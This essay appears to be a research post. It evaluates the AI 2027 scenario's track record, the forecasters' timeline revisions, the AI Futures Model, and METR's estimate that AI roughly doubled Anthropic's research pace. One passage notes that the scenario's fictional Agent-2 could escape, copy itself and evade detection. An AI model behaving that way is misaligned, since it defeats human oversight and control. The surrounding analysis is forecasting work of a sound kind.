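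*Checking in on AI-2027*, an assessment from October 2025, is the earliest attempt by someone outside the project to estimate a single pace. It concluded that events were "late by weeks, not months". In the comments, its author turned this into a pace by reasoning that a target due after four months had taken about five, or 25% longer. A 25% delay over the 21 months before the scenario's most dramatic events moves them from January 2027 to June, and a 33% delay moves them to August. The AI 2027 team used the same method four months later, but *Checking in on AI-2027* reached a much more optimistic result because it relied on two benchmarks and accepted scores from repeated attempts.

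The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by a Hamburg resident who works on introducing AI in companies, follows the scenario more systematically. It divides the scenario into 53 predictions. AI agents gather evidence on each one every week, and the author approves every change of status. In April 2026 the totals were as follows.

| Status | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 14 |
| Ahead | 3 |
| On track | 10 |
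| Behind | 4 |
| Emerging | 13 |
| Not yet testable | 9 |

The author counts 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track, and calls this broadly in line with the 65%. But the 65% is a speed, not a share of predictions. If every prediction came true exactly two months late, the speed would be fairly high but the share on track could be zero. Excluding the nine untestable predictions raises the share to 61%, and counting only the 31 with a clear verdict raises it to 87%.

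The weak point of the Tracker's table is its "emerging" category, because many of the 13 predictions in it are presumably late. The Tracker's author wrote that most of the scenario's predictions about capabilities were behind, but the table lists only four predictions of any kind as behind. When someone later asked which capabilities were late, the author conceded that many looked broadly on time. The author's remaining examples of late predictions were SWE-bench, RE-Bench, the size of training runs and, above all, the speed-up of AI research.

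The Tracker's main finding is that risks are arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. Its leading example is Mythos Preview's hacking, which it matches to Agent-2 in early 2027 and considers about a year early. FutureSearch compares the same model with the late-2025 passage about Agent-1, which makes it a few months late. FutureSearch also notes that Mythos had not reached the level of Agent-2, which in the story could escape, copy itself and evade detection. The example is early or late depending on which passage a grader picks, so I don't think it supports a general pattern.

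FutureSearch admits that a story is hard to score and lists parallels with real events instead. In the scenario, the Pentagon contracts directly with OpenBrain in early 2026, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. In the scenario's May 2027, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions inside the company. The American government labeled Anthropic as a whole a "supply chain risk" in February 2026, after the company refused some of its demands, and a judge blocked the designation. The first parallel is a success for the forecast, though the contract came a little earlier than predicted. The second is so loose that several other outcomes would have fit about as well.

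Steve Newman's main criticism on Second Thoughts was that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and datacenter construction, which are only indirectly related to what AI can do in the real world. The objection is stronger against the plain average, nearly half of which is compute, than against the category average that the authors preferred. It also matters less now because revenue, the measure closest to practical use, has since moved well ahead of the scenario.

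In October 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from many groups and ranked AI 2027 among the most accurate. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. AI 2027's pace was 10% to 30% too fast, which is a very good result compared with these errors, though a scenario that errs toward speed will look good in any period when most people underestimate AI.

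### The authors as their own graders

Few people have estimated the pace independently of AI 2027's authors, so the authors' figures have little outside confirmation. Todd's ranking cites their own 70% to 90%, the Tracker uses their grading as one of its reference points, and Newman started from their 65%. Only the October assessment and the arguments beneath it used separate calculations, and their conclusions ranged from a month's delay to one commenter's suggestion of "ai-2029 or even later".

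The authors could have made their predictions look more accurate through their grading choices. They decided which 15 predictions to include, how to group them, what counted as the starting score and which real company to compare with OpenBrain. If time horizons were one of five equally weighted categories, using the replacement curve's grade of 1.04 instead of the published curve's 0.66 would raise the average by about eight percentage points.

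However, several of their choices lowered the grade. They preferred the lower of two averages, used a high starting score for SWE-bench, and gave themselves a 0.17 for uplift, which Kokotajlo himself found harsh. They also published a spreadsheet with every prediction and result, so anyone who distrusts the weighting can redo it. On balance, the total shows little sign of bias. The more serious problem is that nearly every published estimate depends on one team's judgment, so an error in that judgment would take longer to notice.

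### Extrapolating from 2025 to the takeoff

Even a perfect grade for 2025 might be weak evidence about 2027. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* recalled that nobody had thought the 2025 predictions especially radical, and suggested that even a committed skeptic would not have expected them to be much further off. Another commenter, who was such a skeptic, expected roughly the same technical progress as the scenario until the start of 2027. This commenter's disagreement began with Agent-2, which more or less completes the automation of AI research. They saw that as a jump rather than an extrapolation.

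Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* was written jointly by people on both sides of that dispute. Both sides expect AI to spread gradually through the economy before anyone builds AI that matches top experts at everything. They also agree that such an AI would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade, but they disagree, mainly, about whether it will arrive that soon.

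Evidence can only shift someone's opinion between competing views if it is more likely under one view than the other. For example, a reader might give a 20% chance to a takeoff in 2027 or soon after. If believers in that takeoff gave an 80% chance to results like those of 2025, and skeptics gave 60%, the reader's odds would rise from 0.25 to 0.33, which makes the chance 25%. These numbers are invented, but the AI Digest survey suggests that the real difference was even smaller. Respondents who expected machines to surpass people after 2030 forecast slightly better than those who expected it by 2030, but the margin could easily be chance.

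Newman argued that the two views would hardly diverge before very capable AI arrived. Lifland disagreed and expected plenty of evidence before then, but he worried that people would not look for it or interpret it properly. The speed-up of AI research should be the most informative evidence, because the scenario's takeoff depends on it directly. It was also the measure furthest behind in 2025.

In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimates of progress at Anthropic to calculate that AI's acceleration of its own development was five months ahead of the scenario, at about the level the scenario gives for April 2027. At the constant pace of 0.17 from the February grading, it would have reached only the scenario's level for July 2025. METR's figures are for one company and have a wide range. It estimated that Anthropic was progressing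 at twice the historical rate but would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Still, no plausible error in these figures would make the extrapolation correct, so the pace in 2025 was useless for predicting 2026 on the measure that matters most to the takeoff.

The same caution applies now that the numbers are favorable. Tadepalli (2026) accepts in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but argues that this is evidence only about automating AI research. An AI that outdoes every AI researcher might still need data from medicine, law or engineering that is slow to collect, and METR's report does not address whether it would. People who expected progress to stall at that point have no reason to change their minds just because progress before it is fast.

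AI 2027 was similarly careful in February, guessing that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident that a takeoff would or would not begin in 2027.

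## Updating the forecast dates from 2025 to late 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecast dates later several times during 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. By November 2026 the dates were again close to the scenario's original schedule. The outcomes of the 2025 predictions contributed to some of these changes, but usually less than new measurements and fixes to the forecasting model did.

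The dates refer to different milestones. The Automated Coder (AC) and the slightly more demanding Superhuman Coder (SC) can do all of an AI company's coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can also replace the company's researchers. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the authors mean by AGI, matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
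|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | | 2030 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
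| August 2026 | SAR | About the end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | SAR | During 2027 | During 2027 |

The TED-AI dates for April 2026 are approximate, because the authors reported only that both medians had moved about a year and a half sooner. Since August 2026, the authors have based their forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. Some authors had already assumed this, but others had not thought much about it.

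### Longer timelines during 2025

Kokotajlo's median for AGI had been 2027 since the end of 2022. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic persuaded him that an AI could master the benchmarks and still need time to close the gap between benchmark tasks and real work. Lifland had started from much later dates, with a median of 2060 in 2021 and 2038 at the start of 2024. In April 2025 the two versions of the team's timelines model gave 2027 and 2028 for a Superhuman Coder. AI Futures Project explains that Lifland chose 2030 for a Superhuman Coder because the model might be wrong or incomplete, then added a year to get 2031 for AGI.

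In July, Lifland moved his AGI forecast two years later, to 2033, because of corrections to the timelines model and METR's trial, in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. The trial's 2025 result also later lowered AI 2027's grade for research uplift. The missed benchmark targets can't have influenced Lifland's July forecast, since they weren't due until the end of August.

Kokotajlo moved his forecast to the end of 2029 in August, after talking to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The argument he endorsed was probably close to the one in Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). Greenblatt had thought AI might progress very fast in 2025, perhaps reaching a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Horizons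 had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was roughly 50% faster than usual, without a very large jump.

Greenblatt then asked when AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time if horizons doubled every 170 days. A month of work is about 167 hours, or 400 times GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Reaching that length would take 8.6 doublings, or four years. He thought AI might start to speed up its own research substantially at about that point.

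The August revision therefore came from AI's performance in 2025, though nobody had graded the scenario's predictions yet. The comparison with AI 2027 mattered most in November, when Kokotajlo gave his date as "around 2030" and explained that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, but he moved his median by only about half a year. Lifland moved his date to 2035 that month because of early results from a new model.

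### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project released the new model, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. It simulates AI progress in terms of effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a company trains on twice as many chips and finds methods that need a third as much computation for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold.

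In the model, better algorithms come from research, which needs coding, computing power for experiments, and "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding until it reaches the Automated Coder milestone. It then improves at research taste until it reaches the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone. After that, progress either keeps accelerating or slows down, depending on whether AI improves at research faster than new ideas become harder to find.

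In the first version, forecasters used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive. They chose the horizon it would need, and the model calculated how much effective compute would produce that horizon. Kokotajlo's median requirement was an 80% success rate on tasks that take three years of human work. The model runs many simulations with different values for each uncertain quantity, and the spread of the results gives a probability for each date.

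The new model predicted full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. Its announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), attributes much of the difference to AI speeding up AI research less in the new model before that point. In a hypothetical case, an Automated Coder that would take six years of unaided research would arrive in four years if AI made progress 1.5 times as fast on average, but in about five and a half years if AI made progress only 1.1 times as fast.

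METR's 2025 trial had already lowered the authors' estimate of how much AI was helping, so it presumably contributed to this change. But most of the change seems to come from correcting errors in the old model, including the one that exaggerated AI's help with research. With Lifland's settings, those corrections had already moved the model's forecast date by more than two years.

The authors' own dates changed less than the model's. Lifland's moved by about a year and a half, from a Superhuman Coder in 2030 to an Automated Coder in early 2032. His moved less because he had never fully believed the old model. He didn't fully believe the new one either. His date for the Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the model's, but his date for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier because the model left out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy. He expected about three years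 between the two milestones, compared with about six in the model.

### What the newspapers got wrong

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the AI 2027 team had postponed its predictions. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates later, but the newspapers mixed up several kinds of forecast and exaggerated the change.

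2027 had been only the most likely year for a milestone such as AGI, but the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident it would arrive then. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared 2027 with the new model's central result, so they measured the change from an old mode to something closer to a median. Kokotajlo's AGI median had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030, but measuring from the middle of 2027 would make the change look like three and a half years.

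The same four papers mistook the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's forecast. At the time, the site showed results with Lifland's settings by default and had a note about this in its top left corner. Lifland expected AGI about four years later than Kokotajlo. Counting from mid-2027 to Lifland's median of January 2035 would give a delay of seven and a half years, three times the actual change in Kokotajlo's median.

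The website's dates came from a single run with every setting at its median, so they weren't quite Lifland's medians either. Such a run can give a very different date from the median of many runs. For example, a project might have two stages, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each stage is one year, so a run with median settings finishes in two. But both stages take one year only 36% of the time, and the median for the whole project is eleven years.

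The project accepted some responsibility for the confusion because it hadn't reported its old medians or new modes very prominently. It also changed the website's default settings to Kokotajlo's.

### Why the dates moved forward in April 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's revised set of tasks and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he reduced the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

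A simple calculation shows which of Kokotajlo's changes mattered more. It assumes a one-hour starting horizon, a 2,000-hour work year, and a constant doubling time.

| Horizon needed | Doubling time | Doublings | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work | 5.5 months | 12.6 | 69 months |
| 3 years of work | 4 months | 12.6 | 50 months |
| 1 year of work | 4 months | 11.0 | 44 months |

The faster doubling time moves the forecast 19 months earlier, and the lower requirement moves it only six. The full model gives earlier dates than any of these calculations because it also includes growth that speeds up over time.

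AI Futures Project also mentioned Claude Code's revenue and the researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research sooner than the project did. It gave their opinions little weight, but noted that not hearing such opinions would have been evidence for later dates.

The grade of 65% was also supporting evidence. At that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in 2028, which matched Kokotajlo's new date but was two years earlier than Lifland's, so Lifland can't have relied on it much. Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which came out at the end of 2025, were better evidence and affected both forecasts. Kokotajlo had lengthened his timelines in August 2025, partly because of what GPT-5 could do, and models released a few months later helped to shorten them again.

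### Coding uplift and revenue as new inputs

By August the forecasters were less happy with time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They added two other ways of estimating when it would arrive and gave the most weight to coding uplift, which is how much AI speeds up software engineers.

The simplest version takes the part of the uplift above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20x for an Automated Coder. The time remaining is then

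5 × log₂((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months,

or May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because its doubling time shrinks as AI gets closer to automating all coding.

Both starting values came from weak evidence. The rise that Anthropic's staff reported, from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, implies a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months also reflected the opinions of Lifland and Greenblatt. The formula gives May 2029 if the current uplift was 1.2x, near the top of the range in METR's second experiment, and September 2027 if it was the 4x that staff reported.

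In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey from the company, finding that its small sample, coarse questions and framing meant it gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Such flaws affect the growth rate less than the level, but people's expectations of AI also rose during the seven months, which may have raised their estimates.

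The other new method used revenue. The leading company's annualized revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and was rising by about 15 points a year. Forecasters guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn and see when the trend would reach that amount. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

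All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him more confident. But he chose the settings for all of them, which weakens the agreement as evidence, and the authors acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favored values that confirmed their views. Lifland kept a much later median because models have errors nobody has found and because useful training data may be hard to get. He gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive after October 2070. Kokotajlo's equivalent date was April 2030.

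The August update is the only one that shows how much grading AI 2027 changed a forecast. By then the authors thought AI was moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which would bring an Automated Coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because of this. His median had moved by about seven months since April, so the grading explains roughly a seventh of the change. The 75% estimate already included results from 2026.

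### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The largest revision followed an investigation inside Anthropic. A METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

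The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterward. METR estimates that the pace has risen to 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate includes models that Anthropic has not released, and their scores make it much harder to argue that there was one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone looking only at public models could make that argument.

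METR guessed that AI was causing most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial speedup in late 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still couldn't, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it soon might.

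Anthropic had known for some time that this kind of acceleration was possible. In its public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The AI Futures Project published its cautious August update without access to any of this.

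### From a doubled pace to an AI researcher in 2027

On 10 November, five days after METR's report, every forecaster in the AI Futures Project's new update predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo had been the one who expected a Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, with even odds of its arrival before 2029. He wrote on X that he felt fear, sadness and anger.

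The authors calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The figure follows from METR's two main estimates. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI causes 80% of the increase, its contribution is

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

Kokotajlo's August model had given less than a 4% chance of 1.7x or more by November, and the other authors' models had given even less.

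Lifland and colleagues put this acceleration five months ahead of AI 2027. That lead is harder to reproduce than the 1.7x. AI 2027 assumed that algorithms account for about half of AI progress, so 1.7x overall progress requires algorithmic research to be about 2.4 times as fast. The scenario reaches that level around the turn of the year, less than two months after the update, so by this calculation the lead is less than two months. AI is ahead of schedule either way, but the size of the lead depends on how a forecaster converts between algorithmic and overall speed-ups.

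The authors then estimated the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimated arrival of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
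| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these results rest on data from the same company, so they support one another less than independent results would. The February 2027 date also comes from a small and unusual set of simulations, in which AI had typically matched a median human researcher's taste by September 2026. When the authors kept only simulations that also had a 1.2x speed-up in May, the date moved later. They hadn't settled on why their model had been wrong, and they published quickly because they considered the news urgent.

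When a model gives an observation less than a 4% chance, the model may be wrong, or the measurement may be too high. METR's own range goes down to 1.3x. Someone who had trusted the August model would normally settle between its prediction and METR's estimate, with a speed-up below 1.7x and a date later than the filtered simulations give. The authors did choose a later date than February, but it is unclear how much they allowed for errors in METR's estimate.

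AI 2027's results for 2025 had almost no effect on this revision. In the February grading, AI was furthest behind the scenario on research uplift, the measure closest to METR's. METR's period of faster progress includes the last three months of 2025, but outsiders could not see the acceleration in Anthropic's internal data at the time.

### Doubts about the acceleration

Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can fully check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. According to 凤凰网, the missing material includes the specific evidence that training compute didn't cause the acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are also missing.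 Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and has not seen the full version.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes other limits on METR's independence. Anthropic let METR use its models for free, though METR took no payment. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. None of this suggests that METR inflated its result. A company about to sell shares might not want investors to read that it was close to a safety threshold, though it might equally want them to hear that its research had doubled in speed.

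The public figures are also consistent with a much smaller acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models. If progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the increase, AI's contribution is only 1.32x. Greenblatt had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for 2026, so the result would be slightly above that range rather than far above it.

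METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. Only the first explanation would considerably weaken the case for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

Another possible cause is faster growth in computing power for experiments. Tadepalli notes that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experiment compute. If Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend predicted, a model by Greenblatt implies that progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Anthropic would also have good reason to buy more, since more productive researchers can make use of more experiments. I find this the most persuasive objection to the 80%, although AI would still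 deserve some of the credit if its help made the extra experiments worth running.

Another objection concerns how much AI would have to speed up each researcher. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast. If people's work and experiment compute matter equally, and compute stays fixed, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of the work done, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, so she estimates that the speed-up needed by now is about 10x. Anthropic's staff reported 12x in informal Slack polls in October, which seems consistent with her estimate.

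Tadepalli thinks such figures are implausible. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing power, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3x. This leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the total speed-up must be higher. But that alone can't explain the gap between 1.3x and 12x, and people probably exaggerate more when they estimate a multiple than when they say what they would give up.

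Tadepalli also asks how Google DeepMind caught up in the fall of 2026 if better internal models determine which company leads. DeepMind's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like Anthropic's. Anthropic could still be far ahead with models it hasn't released, but a company whose research really went twice as fast should eventually pull ahead publicly too.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested models directly on AI research and found that they could not match a training method that people had recently invented.

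This result doesn't contradict METR's, because an AI that can't do original research by itself can still make human researchers much faster. METR found the same weakness in the most important parts of training. The result still matters for the forecast because a Superhuman AI Researcher has to work without people, and on this task the models fell short only a few months before the period when the authors expect one. But one task is a small sample, and Anthropic's unreleased models are presumably better than the ones Epoch AI could test.

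Other forecasters still give much later dates. The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave dates decades later than the AI Futures Project's, for a milestone that resembles TED-AI more than a Superhuman AI Researcher. The institute polled the panel before METR's report. Its members would probably give earlier dates now, but one report about one company seems unlikely to close such a large gap.

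The panel's members may doubt, as Tadepalli does, that automating AI research leads quickly to AI that can do everything else. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also separates these questions. He considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI research will soon be automated, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

The panel's dates still seem too late to me, given how far superforecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue for 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) disagrees more moderately in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He thinks forecasters are right to have moved their dates earlier recently, but worries that some people are overreacting. Many of the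 changes look to him like corrections that people should have made months before.
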